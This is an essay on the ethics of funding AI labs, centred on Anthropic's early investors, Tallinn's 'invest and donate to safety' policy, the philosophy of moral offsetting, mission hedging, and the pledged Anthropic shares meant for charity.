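Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI risk, says that Anthropic invited him to invest in its first round, at a valuation of $1 billion. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was worth $1.6 trillion after its first week on the stock market. Later share issues would have reduced an early investor's percentage stake, but by declining he still gave up a very large gain.

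He says he refused because he did not want to add to the risk of human extinction. He also did not want to signal that starting another lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. And he worried that owning part of the company would bias what he thought and said about it.

Anthropic had invited a number of people known for worrying about AI to invest, and Wei Dai suspects that it wanted their implicit approval. He also considered that it might have wanted them to hold it to account, but he recalls that people like him would have invested through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the shares. Its manager, who was not known for worrying about AI risk, would have cast all the votes. Anthropic's side explained that start-ups often do this. Wei Dai believes this but points out that such vehicles can also pass the votes on to the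 investors.

Only his first reason depends on whether his money would have made a difference. If a venture firm had been ready to replace him immediately, his refusal would not have slowed Anthropic, but he would still have avoided vouching for the company and could still write about it without a large financial stake in it.

But his refusal in 2021 did little to warn others, because he seems not to have mentioned it in public until 2023. He had formed his view of Dario Amodei partly from a private document, and he thought it bad manners to discuss it openly. Because of the delay, his own later account is the only public evidence of why he declined.

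### Whether somebody else would have paid

In 2025 Tallinn defended his investment on LessWrong, in reply to a long essay criticising Anthropic. People often ask him why he invests in a technology he fears, and he thinks they wrongly assume that AI would arrive much more slowly if he did not. He was certain that Anthropic's founders could have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation. He argued that without him, venture firms would probably have funded the company from the start, as they did several other companies founded by former OpenAI employees.

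A simple formula captures the core of this defence. Let *p* be the chance that nobody replaces the funder's money, and *d* the delay that would follow if nobody did:

expected speed-up = *p* × *d*

An investor might think there is a 10 percent chance that nobody else would supply her $50 million if she declined, and that without it the lab would bring about dangerous AI 100 days later. On those estimates, her money speeds up dangerous AI by an expected ten days. If she is certain that someone else would replace it, the expected speedup is zero, however large the sum. This calculation slightly understates her effect, since founders lose time while they look for another investor.

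Estimating *p* is the hard part. A funder usually hears about other offers from the lab's founders, who have an incentive to say the round is nearly full. Some of the companies Tallinn had in mind may also have raised their money after ChatGPT, when investors were far keener on AI than in early 2021. But the essay, which argues that nobody should have funded Anthropic, accepts that venture firms were already interested enough to provide a few hundred million dollars. Since even a critic accepts this, *p* was probably low for the first round.

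FTX's $500 million looks harder to replace. It made up 86 percent of the second round, and it went to a company with no product on sale, before ChatGPT had shown how much money a chatbot might earn. Other investors might have put in only part of that amount, or wanted voting rights in return. If early funders are to blame for speeding up Anthropic, FTX probably contributed more than Tallinn and Moskovitz did, though those two have had to answer for it much more often.

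Tallinn hoped to displace money from less careful investors, but a venture firm that loses its place in Anthropic's round can put the same $10 million into another AI company. In that case, his investment changes who owns Anthropic, but less careful investors still put as much money into the field, and his own money adds to the total.

### When each funder is replaceable but the group is not

Counting each funder's effect separately can make a large effect vanish. Imagine a lab that needs $100 million and will start 200 days late if it falls short. It asks ten investors for $20 million each, so any five of them are enough. Each is 90 percent likely to agree, and nobody else is willing to pay. The effect of a refusal then depends heavily on how many investors refuse together:

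| Investors who refuse together | Chance that this stops the round | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 percent | 4 hours |
| 4 | 11 percent | 23 days |
| 5 | 41 percent | 82 days |
| 6 | 100 percent | 200 days |

By refusing together, the six investors could have delayed the lab by 200 days. Yet each can truthfully say that her own refusal would have delayed it by an expected four hours, which adds up to one day across all six.

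Kutz tried to close this kind of gap with his idea of participation. Another way is to divide the 200 days equally among the investors who paid. That seems a fair way to share a duty of repair, but it is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to invest, because she needs to know what her own refusal would achieve.

Replaceability also depends on what other people think is acceptable. If doubts about the lab made each of the nine other investors only 50 percent likely to agree, one more refusal would stop the round about 25 percent of the time. The expected delay would be 49 days, about 300 times as long. An investor who persuades others to hesitate makes her own refusal more likely to stop the round. Wei Dai gave up that chance by keeping quiet in 2021.

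Tallinn has a good answer to all this if venture firms outside the group were ready to invest. If a single firm had been willing to put in the whole $100 million, the lab would have started on time even if all ten investors had refused. The argument from joint causation would then apply to a group that includes the venture firms, and investors worried about AI could not have decided for those firms.

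### What the replacement would have been like

Two investors offering the same amount of money may want different things. Tallinn believes Anthropic's founders turned to people like him because they did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, the investment hardly affected whether Anthropic existed, but gave it more freedom to put research ahead of sales.

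In the example of the $50 million investor, her money has a 90 percent chance of changing only who owns the lab. The expected good of her investment equals the expected harm if having her as an owner instead of someone less careful does as much good as about 11 extra days to prepare for dangerous AI. An owner with real influence should be able to do that much good.

However, the founders kept control of Anthropic regardless of who invested, which limited the good or harm an investor could do by being careful or careless. Tallinn could not get the company to support even a pause in AI development. In 2023 Anthropic declined to sign an open letter calling for one, and he told Semafor that his "Plan A failed". He still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen.

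Venture investors soon became involved too. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, joined the board when Anthropic raised its third round in 2023. So for about two years, the founders got much of their money from people with similar worries. Those years may have mattered, since a company's early habits can last. But a funder who hopes to keep commercial owners out has to ask who will provide the money once the lab needs billions of dollars.

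FTX's stake in Anthropic shows the risk of relying on a careful owner. Bankman-Fried said he cared about AI risk, yet within two years of the investment FTX was bankrupt and its Anthropic shares were for sale. The estate had to raise money for FTX's creditors, so it had little reason to prefer buyers who worried about AI. The new owners gained little power over Anthropic because the shares carried no votes, but voting shares could be sold the same way.

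### Approval is harder to replace than cash

One participant in the exchange thought it was fine to invest in Anthropic and say publicly that this was not an endorsement. He argued that a small investment would not change how much money the founders made, and that other investors would hardly notice whether a worried person had taken part. He warned against a "purity spiral", in which people compete to show how morally pure they are.

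A critic replied that most of Anthropic's early staff worked there because people concerned with safety seemed to approve of it. On this view, much of the company's value depended on that approval. A venture firm could invest as much as Tallinn did, but its investment would not reassure researchers who fear AI that a lab is worth joining. Open Philanthropy's grant may have given researchers similar reassurance about OpenAI.

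The essay's author argued that Anthropic might have lost a large part of its support if everyone who worried about AI had turned it down. The author admitted that refusing would also have alienated the founders and removed whatever influence safety advocates had over the company. Tallinn conceded that naming sympathetic investors might have helped with early recruitment, but he was not sure that it had. He had taken the danger seriously enough to discuss it with Yudkowsky around the time he invested. In retrospect, it was not obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had declined.

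The investors' reputations are hard to separate from the founders'. Anthropic's first announcement mentioned its team's earlier work on GPT-3 and on several well-known safety projects, and a researcher deciding whether to join probably cared more about working with those people than about who had paid for the computers. One employee who joined in 2021 says he thought joining was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and he doesn't mention the investors. But a funder's approval could have tipped a few close decisions without being the main reason for joining, and with only about 40 employees, Anthropic would have noticed the loss of even four or five good researchers.

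The critic also doubted that someone could invest and still speak freely. He argued that companies expect their investors not to attack them and may exclude those who do from later funding rounds. Someone with a large stake also has good reason to stay silent, since he will lose money by supporting strict regulation and will face pressure from people who want his help.

Tallinn said in 2023 that he was not sure Anthropic, or anyone, should be working with such dangerous technology. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in December 2026 that the process of AI helping to build more AI "needs to stop", though people could keep using existing models. He also welcomed the US government's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Moskovitz said in November 2026 that Anthropic and every other frontier lab should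 slow down.

These statements are good evidence that owning a stake in a company does not always make an investor loyal to it. But both men are already very rich, and Moskovitz had moved his shares into a nonprofit before he made his statement, so an investor with more to lose might behave differently. Their criticism also came after their approval had already had most of its effect. Tallinn's opinion matters to a small start-up that needs to hire cautious researchers, but a company worth $1.6 trillion can recruit without his approval.

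The essay suggested that investors publish their specific concerns before they put money in. Researchers could then see an investor's doubts alongside the investor's name, and the company's leaders would have specific concerns to answer. Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a real drawback, but he did not commit to doing this. The precaution would have taken little effort, and if Anthropic had refused his money because he described his fears in public, he would have learned something important about the company.

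### Choosing for everyone in the same position

Tallinn accepted one criticism of his investment as fair. He thought an investor should perhaps choose a policy for everyone in a similar position, instead of asking only what her own money will do. If they all invest because someone else would do so in their place, the lab gets its money, but it may not if they all refuse.

He connected this idea with functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if deciding for everyone who uses the same decision procedure. For example, if two copies of a computer program face the same choice in separate rooms, they will do the same thing, so each should pick the option that is best when both pick it. A copy that cooperates can expect the other to cooperate too, even though neither choice causes the other.

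This could make a great difference in the invented round of ten investors. An investor who decides only for herself can expect her refusal to delay the lab by four hours. If three others will decide exactly as she does, she should count the 23-day delay that all four refusals would cause.

Tallinn had cited Wei Dai's refusal as an example of such reasoning, but Dai answered that he had not reasoned this way. He has worked on similar theories and is unsure how to apply them in practice. His best guess is that people's decisions have very little of the connection this reasoning requires. Two investors may both fear AI but differ in how much risk they tolerate, what they think is ethical and how far they trust Dario Amodei. Perhaps only copies of a person in other possible worlds decide exactly as that person does. For real investors, Dai prefers ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

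One participant in the discussion tried to rescue the idea by suggesting that it works by degrees, so that an investor would give some weight to people who reason roughly as she does. Another raised the further objection that someone who refuses only because she believes in functional decision theory can expect the same of others who believe in it, but most investors have never heard of it and will keep investing.

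Wei Dai seems right about investors who are strangers to one another. Tallinn observed that his policy resembled those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded. But people can make the same choice for different reasons, so the resemblance does not mean that Moskovitz would have refused if Tallinn had.

Ordinary ethics has a version of the idea that needs no such connection. A person who walks across a newly sown lawn does no visible damage, but most people would think it unfair of her to rely on everyone else keeping off. Her choice doesn't control theirs, but she is claiming an exception that she would not allow others. An investor who wants fewer labs but funds a new one because others will fund it anyway may be open to a similar complaint. She can reply that venture firms, unlike the people who keep off the lawn, are not holding back, so her restraint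 would protect nothing.

The investors in Anthropic's first round could also have coordinated more simply, by talking to each other. A few wealthy people supplied most of the money for AI safety in 2021, and several of them knew each other. They could have agreed to invest only if Anthropic made written promises about racing, or not to invest at all. A venture firm could still have invested without those conditions. But the founders wanted sympathetic backers and their approval, so the group could have asked for more than any one member could get alone.

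### Whether Anthropic made AI safer

If Anthropic has reduced the danger on balance, its first investors did nothing that needs excusing. Its supporters can point to the safety frameworks that rival labs copied and the laws that followed. Anthropic also trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Tallinn cited this as a reason to think Anthropic was unusually careful, and also praised its method of training models to follow a written set of principles.

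A supporter in the 2025 exchange argued more broadly that if people who fear AI refuse to work on it, the labs will hire researchers who fear it less. He thought this mattered more than the small delay the refusals might cause. He also thought the best safety research would come from people who work with the most advanced models, which few researchers outside a frontier lab can do.

Critics answer that Anthropic soon began to compete on capabilities. According to a leaked presentation, it told prospective investors in 2023 that it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. That July it offered a version of Claude that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In October 2024, ahead of its rivals, it released a system that could operate a computer by itself. Each of these gave other labs something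 to match. The essay concedes that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI but still calls it reckless.

The critics also doubt that safety work at Anthropic made much difference. They argue that customers and regulators would have pushed any lab to stop its chatbot from insulting people or helping criminals, and the essayist saw no breakthrough on the harder problem of controlling systems more capable than people. Employees and supporters of Anthropic reject that judgement. Even if they are right, the fact that rivals copied Anthropic's frameworks is better evidence that Anthropic influenced them than that it made them safer, since a lab can publish a framework and change little else.

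Estimating how much Anthropic added to the race is just as hard. Its founders had led much of the work on GPT-3, and without the new company they might have stayed at OpenAI and helped it move faster. Splitting one strong team in two may have slowed each half for a while, but it also put another competitor close to the front.

Anthropic's restraint was clearest in 2022, when it had money from its first two rounds to spend and kept Claude for research. The strongest evidence of racing comes from later years, when commercial investors provided most of the funding. This counts partly in the early backers' favour. But Anthropic said in its first announcement that it meant to build more capable systems and deploy them, and Tallinn had recognised from the start that the company might speed up the competition. In 2021, when Anthropic was small and wanted their approval as well as their money, both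 he and Moskovitz had reason to ask for a written limit on racing.

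## Investing in AI and giving the gains to safety

Tallinn has another defence of his investments, which could succeed even if Anthropic made the race worse. In the 2025 exchange he described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". If his donations remove more danger than his investments add, people are safer than if he had not invested. Philosophers have long debated a similar claim by travellers who fly and then pay to have trees planted.

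### Tallinn's policy

By 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, according to Semafor. He gives three reasons for his policy. Well-known AI founders can raise money without him, so he thinks refusing to invest would change little. He gives away more when he is richer. And safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to be worth most.

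Tallinn gives much of the money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which he finances. Its grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86 percent of this went to work on AI. For 2026 the fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million, possibly more, including new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Tallinn said in 2025 that about half of his giving does not appear on the fund's list of grants.

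Tallinn admits to two problems. The first is that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. Anthropic's listing should help, since shareholders who are free to sell now have a public market. The second is what he calls sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a grant does good or harm. For example, a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it easier to sell. He says this doubt comes up repeatedly when the fund debates its grants.

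Tallinn does not describe his policy as offsetting. If he is right that venture firms would have replaced his money, he has little to offset. The question of offsetting matters more if he is wrong, and for other investors whose money is harder to replace.

### The carbon case

In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome argues that people who emit greenhouse gases normally do an injustice to those they harm, so they should offset their emissions to zero. *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All Things Considered* explains that for Broome this duty comes before donations that would do more good, because justice nearly always outweighs the duty to improve the world. In a 2012 lecture, *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, Broome argues that justice alone governs what individuals should do about their emissions. We owe justice to particular people, so giving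 to one person does not make up for harming another. But Broome thinks a person who successfully offsets all her emissions harms nobody and therefore wrongs nobody.

Barry and Cullity (2021) studied the general question of when pairing a risky act with one that reduces risk makes both acceptable, in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*. In a later paper, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, they imagine Meg, whose motor boat releases a toxin that endangers people downstream. She runs a machine that removes the same amount from the same river, so nobody downstream is more likely to fall ill than if she had stayed at home. Greg also releases the toxin but runs his machine in a different river. This reduces the danger to one town while increasing it for another, and it is not clear how he could justify that to the town he endangers.

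Critics think carbon offsetting is closer to what Greg does. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson point out that the weather is chaotic. Burning fuel over the Atlantic in May and planting trees in the Congo Basin in June will lead to different storms in different places decades later, so some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Barry and Cullity answer that nobody can tell in advance who those people will be. They compare offsetting to shaking a bag of numbered balls before someone draws one to decide who will be harmed. Shaking the bag probably changes who is harmed, but it makes nobody's chances worse.

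Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, goes further than most critics. He argues that emitting and then offsetting has a different net result from not emitting, and that the net result is not the only thing that matters.

### Testing the AI case

This debate suggests that an offset must meet four conditions. It must reduce expected harm by at least as much as the original act increased it, help the people whom the act endangered, and come in time. The giver also must not already have owed the money to a good cause.

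Suppose an investor named Reyes puts $10 million into a young lab. Her money speeds up the race and adds one in a million to the chance that AI kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths. John and colleagues estimate that one passenger's return flight from London to Bangkok causes about a thousandth of a death, so Reyes has done as much expected harm as several million such trips. Five years later she sells her shares at a profit of $190 million and gives the whole profit to safety groups.

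Whether giving the gains to safety is enough depends on how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, which nobody knows. Reyes raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a million.

| Assumption about the $190 million | Points removed | At least 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Each $1 million removes 10 points | 1,900 | Yes |
| Each $1 million removes 1 point | 190 | No |
| As in the first line, but 30 percent of the money backfires and adds 10 points per $1 million | 760 | No |
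| As in the first line, but there is a 50 percent chance that she cannot sell in time | 950 | No |
| As in the first line, but $95 million of it only pays what she already owed | 950 | No |

Reyes breaks even if each million she gives removes about 5.3 points. If other investors were 90 percent likely to replace her money, she added only an expected 100 points, and her giving at least offsets them on every line of the table.

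Some people would ask for more than an equal reduction. In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster considers the view that the moral reason for the good act must be two or three times as strong as the reason against the bad one. If that means removing at least twice the risk, Reyes fails this test even in her best case.

Sign uncertainty also makes it hard to be confident of having done enough. *Offsetting is more expensive than it's assumed* considers a donor who wants to be 99 percent sure. If she thinks a type of work has more than a 1 percent chance of doing net harm, giving more to it cannot make her that sure, because a larger gift would do more damage if the work is harmful. She might become that sure by spreading her money over several types of work.

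Offsetting AI risk meets the condition about helping the same people better than offsetting carbon does. Extinction would kill everyone, so making it less likely helps nearly everybody Reyes endangered. The exceptions are people who die of other causes before she donates, who bore the extra risk and get nothing in return. The condition is harder to meet for smaller harms. If the lab's model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients gain little from research on controlling superhuman AI.

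Askell (2016) challenges this condition in *Can we offset immorality?*, arguing that if offsetting is acceptable because it leaves the world better overall, it should not matter whether the people who benefit resemble the victims. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, the philosopher Brian Berkey imagines that Jennifer has wrongly exposed a wealthy neighbourhood to a dangerous gas. With $1,000 she could reduce the risk there, remove the same amount of gas from a much poorer neighbourhood, or give the money to a malaria charity. Berkey finds it implausible that she has stronger reasons to help the wealthy residents. If he and Askell are right, SFF's grants for other causes could also count towards an offset.

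Delay is a much bigger problem for AI than for carbon. Broome estimates that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. Barry and Cullity calculate that if offsets take effect a year late on average, the remaining harm is only about four hours of lost life, because the gases would otherwise stay in the air for more than a thousand years. Reyes's donation will do no good if the catastrophe comes first, and even if it doesn't, researchers need time to turn the money into results. If she is rich enough, she could reduce the problem by donating other money at the start and keeping the later profit as repayment.

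Barry and Cullity illustrate the rule about money already owed with the example of a boat owner. People downstream have paid him to remove 100 units of toxin. He does so, then goes boating and releases 100 units. He cannot count the removal as an offset, because he already owed it to them. Similarly, if Reyes had already promised safety groups $95 million from her existing fortune and pays them out of her profit instead, half of the $190 million buys no extra safety.

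An investor who has pledged to give away half of whatever she earns is harder to judge. She must now give away $95 million of the profit, but she owes that sum only because she invested, so it still seems to count. Foerster considers the view that only a gift beyond the call of duty can offset a wrong. On that view, if the rich have a duty to give away most of their money even without a pledge, Reyes may have little left to give that could count.

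### Removing danger and paying others to stop

Barry and Cullity distinguish between removing a danger and preventing someone else from creating one. Suppose a man pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a polluting boat trip and then takes an equally polluting trip himself. The river is no dirtier than if Ned had gone, but Barry and Cullity think the man has still imposed a risk on the people downstream and should get no credit for stopping Ned.

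Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, objects that this rule can leave the people downstream worse off. In his example, the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, and each boat trip adds 100. The man can spend $100 on removing 100 units, but then Ned also goes boating and the river ends up with 1,100. Or he can spend $50 on removing 50 units and pay Ned $50 to stay at home, which leaves 1,050. Barry and Cullity's rule permits the first plan and forbids the second, though the second is safer and costs the same.

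Berkey proposes that the man must spend at least what it would cost to remove all his own pollution, but may use whatever mix of methods reduces the risk most. He may not use Ned's plan to do wrong as a reason to spend less. If no machine can remove the toxin, he must not go boating.

Research on controlling AI models is like the machine, and persuading a rival lab to slow down is like paying Ned. Tallinn's published philanthropic priorities include proposals for liability laws, certified data centres, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. On Barry and Cullity's view, he would get no credit for stopping other companies from racing. But these rules would also restrain Anthropic, and reducing the danger from a lab he helped to fund is closer to cleaning up his own pollution.

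Berkey's test is difficult to pass. Removing AI risk has no known price, so an investor cannot tell how much she has to spend. If nobody yet knows a reliable way to remove the risk, Berkey's reasoning suggests that a person who wrongly adds to it cannot make that acceptable by paying other labs to slow down.

### When the risky act pays for the remedy

Foerster's main example is Jeff, who worries about animal suffering but eats meat and donates an extra $200 a year to animal charities. One objection is that it would be even better for him to make the same donation and stay vegetarian. Reyes can answer this objection in a way Jeff can't, because she could not have given away $190 million without making it first.

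Foerster does not count such cases as offsetting. He imagines someone who can rescue five people only by stepping on the foot of a man who blocks the path. The rescuer does not make up for a wrong by saving them, because she had to step on his foot to do it. John and colleagues similarly doubt that a traveller is offsetting when she earns the money for the offset on the polluting trip itself. They suggest that she is choosing the lesser evil.

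Reyes would have a stronger defence if she argued that she chose the lesser evil, but that requires comparing the investment with her other options. She could have donated the $10 million immediately. If each million donated removes 10 points, that would have removed 100 points and added none. Buying shares in the lab removes 900 on balance, so it is the better choice. If each million removes only 1 point, donating immediately removes 10 points, while investing in the lab adds 810 on balance.

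The profit was also uncertain when she invested. If she had a 10 percent chance of making it and would otherwise make nothing, her expected donation was only $19 million. At 10 points per million, that would remove 190 points. A lab that fails would probably speed up the race less, so the expected harm may be smaller too. Still, investors who made a fortune from Anthropic should not judge their original plan as if the profit had been certain.

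A reader of Alexander's *Ethics Offsets* (2015) said that making donations depend on doing harm is like taking hostages. Another reader cited the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who pointed out that parents may have good reason to pay a kidnapper, but the kidnapper cannot use this to justify demanding the money. The same objection applies to an investor who could easily fund safety work today but refuses to unless he can first profit from the race. Tallinn's position is better, because he was giving money away while he could not easily sell his Anthropic shares, and he says his wealth limits how much he can give.

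An investor's motive affects how much blame they deserve more than it affects whether the investment was wrong. Foerster argues that even if a donation cannot make a harmful act permissible, it may leave the person no worse morally overall. That depends partly on why she gives. Someone who donates only to clear her own record deserves less credit than someone who cares about the people or animals she is helping. Tallinn argues that his money will do the most good when AI is moving fast. His argument is about the danger rather than his own record, so he seems to have the right kind of motive.

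### Whether anyone can offset a risk of extinction

Nobody could offset extinction by compensating its victims, because they would all be dead. John and colleagues give the example of Hiroki, who drops a brick on Gemma's foot and then pays her hospital bills. If he instead catches the brick before it lands, he has no injury to compensate. Reyes is trying to do something like catching the brick, which is possible with a risk of extinction if she acts before the catastrophe.

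A harder objection is that some acts are too bad to offset. John and colleagues imagine Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then prevents at least as many deaths by donating to fire safety. Hardly anyone thinks the donation makes the arson acceptable. But if donating to help strangers can excuse a small wrong, it is hard to see why a larger donation couldn't excuse a slightly worse one, and so on up to Marvin's. Anyone who accepts such offsets must either accept that a large enough donation can excuse any wrong or draw a sharp line between two acts that are almost equally bad.

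Alexander had worried about the same problem in *Ethics Offsets*. At the time, estimates put the cost of saving a life through global health charities at $3,340. He imagined a millionaire who donates a hundred times that amount, to be quite sure of saving someone, and then murders a man he dislikes. Alexander could not find a fully satisfying reason why this would be wrong if carbon offsets are fine.

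Two years later Alexander (2017), in *Axiology, Morality, Law*, proposed one. Emitting carbon makes the world worse but breaks no rule that people rely on one another to keep, so a person can make up for it by doing good elsewhere. Murder does break such a rule. Whether an act breaks such a rule matters more than how much harm it does. Alexander would let someone build a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year and prevent 1.1 million tons elsewhere, but he would be uncomfortable if someone spat in a stranger's face and paid to prevent another person from spitting.

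By this standard an investor can offset a stake in a frontier lab, at least for now, because most people consider buying shares ordinary. But Alexander saw a difficulty with offsetting in the similar case of eating meat. Campaigners are trying to persuade people that eating meat is wrong, and someone who eats it while paying for offsets hinders them. Similarly, many people who fear AI are trying to establish a rule against funding the race. Tallinn agrees with much of what they say about the danger, so he has more reason than most investors to worry about weakening that rule.

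Exposing people to a risk of death without their consent could also be wrong, whatever the custom about buying shares. Investors can answer that everyone does this to some degree. Barry and Cullity calculate that an average American who drives for 50 years can expect to take a total of 80 hours of life from young pedestrians, and most people accept that for convenience. But Reyes's expected toll of 8,000 deaths is far larger. Drivers must also have a licence, obey speed limits and carry insurance, while people who fund AI labs face no comparable rules about the risks to others.

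John and colleagues give another example that challenges the idea that only people's chances matter. A mercenary fires into the air so that the bullets will come down on a crowd, then throws the crowd a bulletproof vest. Nobody knows who will pick it up, so each civilian's risk of dying returns to what it was. The mercenary still seems to have acted terribly. An investor can point out that the mercenary was trying to kill people, whereas Reyes would be glad if her investment harmed nobody. This difference is real, but it concerns Reyes's intentions, so she cannot defend her investment solely by its net effect on risk.

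### Whether offsets encourage more of the harm

If giving the gains to safety seems a good excuse for investing in AI, more people may invest. One participant in a discussion of *The case for offsetting meat consumption* argued that "the availability of an offset trivializes the consumption". Askell, quoted in *Axiology, Morality, Law*, warns that it would be terrible to live in a society where people behaved badly and then compensated for it. She also thinks someone who gets used to offsetting will probably do less good than someone who tries to be as moral as possible.

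If many investors copied Tallinn, the labs would have more money early, while the safety groups would have to wait for the profits. The groups might also run out of good projects. In 2025, however, Tallinn said competition for SFF's money was intense, so extra donations were probably still useful then.

Alexander offered a way to limit the excuse. By the estimates he used, a $1,000 donation for advertising could persuade between 20 and 100 people to become vegetarian for a year. If every meat-eater donated instead of giving up meat, nobody would be left to persuade. He therefore proposed that a person must either be vegetarian or donate enough to be 90 percent sure of converting at least two others. Once most people had seen the advertisements, nobody could be that sure, so meat-eaters could no longer use the excuse.

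An investor could adopt a similar rule and buy shares in a lab only while she is confident that her donations will remove at least twice the risk she adds. For Reyes, that means removing more than 10.5 points for every million dollars, and even the best case in the table falls short of that. But an investor who estimates the value of safety work herself has a financial incentive to estimate high, so she should ask people with no stake in the lab to make the estimate.

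The effect of approving such a policy also depends on who hears about it. Some investors will buy shares whether or not anyone approves, and it is better if they give their profits to safety work. Tallinn's policy is good advice for them, but it may do harm if it persuades undecided investors to buy shares when they might otherwise have refused.

### Mission hedging

Tallinn's argument that his philanthropy matters most when AI advances quickly is a case of what economists call mission hedging, rather than offsetting. Mission hedging means holding investments that pay most when the problem a donor wants to solve gets worse. Roth Tran (2017) proposed it for charitable endowments in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer might buy extra tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares rise and the foundation has more money for the extra work.

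In her model, a foundation first chooses its investments. Events then change both the value of those investments and the amount of the activity it opposes, and the foundation spends what it has on reducing that activity. Let *V* be the good that one more dollar would do, and let *r* be the return on an investment. For each dollar in the endowment, moving a little money from ordinary shares into AI shares changes the expected good at this rate:

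Cov(*V*, *r*(AI) − *r*(ordinary)) + E[*V*] × E[*r*(AI) − *r*(ordinary)]

The first term is a covariance, which is positive if AI shares tend to beat ordinary shares when money is most useful. The second is the average value of a dollar multiplied by the average difference in returns. AI shares can therefore be the better choice even if they earn slightly less on average. Most investors spread their money widely to avoid depending on one company's fortunes, but a mission hedger deliberately accepts some of that risk.

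Suppose a foundation has $10 million to invest, and AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. Ordinary shares will be worth $17 million either way. AI shares will be worth $30 million if progress is fast and $4 million if it is slow, so they are also worth $17 million on average. Suppose also that each million dollars spent on safety removes 10 points of risk if progress is fast and 2 if it is slow. The foundation would then remove 154 points on average with AI shares, compared with 102 with ordinary shares.

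But money may be less useful when AI advances quickly, because a three-year research project won't help if dangerous AI is one year away. If a million dollars removes 2 points when progress is fast and 10 when it is slow, AI shares remove an average of 50 points, while ordinary shares still remove 102. Tallinn is right that faster progress calls for more safety work, but his AI shares are a useful hedge only if he can sell them in time and the money can still buy that work in time.

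The basic version of Roth Tran's model also assumes that buying the shares does not increase the activity the foundation opposes. She relaxes this assumption later, but it shows how hedging, which aims to provide money when it is needed, differs from offsetting, which aims to make up for harm the investor caused. The assumption is fairly safe for a small purchase of tobacco shares from another shareholder, because the company receives none of the money. Heavy buying, however, can raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money.

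It is much less safe for a start-up's first funding round. Tallinn's investment gave Anthropic cash to spend on research, so he cannot defend it purely as a hedge. An investor who wants only the hedge can buy shares from an existing shareholder instead.

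## Safety organisations that depend on Anthropic's shares

Tallinn's policy assumes that money made from a lab can pay for work that restrains it. Far more such money may be coming. Anthropic, its founders and its employees have set aside or promised shares worth more than $200 billion for good causes, and some of that will probably reach the groups that test Anthropic's models, campaign for laws to bind it and criticise it in public. Those groups could then lose income if they annoy Anthropic's staff or help pass a law that lowers its share price.

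### Where the money comes from

Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested in Anthropic's first round, moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman told the *New York Times* that they did not want to profit personally from selling the stock, but he would not name the nonprofit (extract posted by Jacobine). Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, wrote that the nonprofit would reinvest the returns and valued the stake at $500 million, but by November 2026 it was worth billions.

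The couple gave up a very large personal gain, which few shareholders do. But the nonprofit now has the financial interest they gave up. Because the couple have not named the nonprofit, outsiders cannot check whether it still holds the shares, who runs it or which groups will receive the money.

Other shareholders have promised much more. The table values their shares at $83 each, the price at which Anthropic sold stock to the public. It uses figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), including TechCrunch's estimates for the employees' gifts and the company's match.

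| Source | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has put in the shares but set no timetable for giving |
| Company's match of employees' gifts | About $46 billion | Depends on what employees give |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $20 billion | Many employees cannot transfer most of their shares until spring 2027 |

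In Anthropic's prospectus, the seven founders describe their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have not decided who will get the money. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how to cast the founders' controlling vote.

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. The company gives three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges and one for every share that a newer employee pledges, so an early employee's gift of $1 million in stock becomes $4 million. Other shareholders bear the cost, as Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

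The Public Benefit Fund holds 5 percent of Anthropic and belongs entirely to the company. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the board may add another 2 percent each time Anthropic's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. If the baseline is $83 a share, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at $124.50. With that addition, the fund would be worth about $148 billion, ignoring any new shares, which is more than double its value at the baseline. Its possible recipients include established charities and workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

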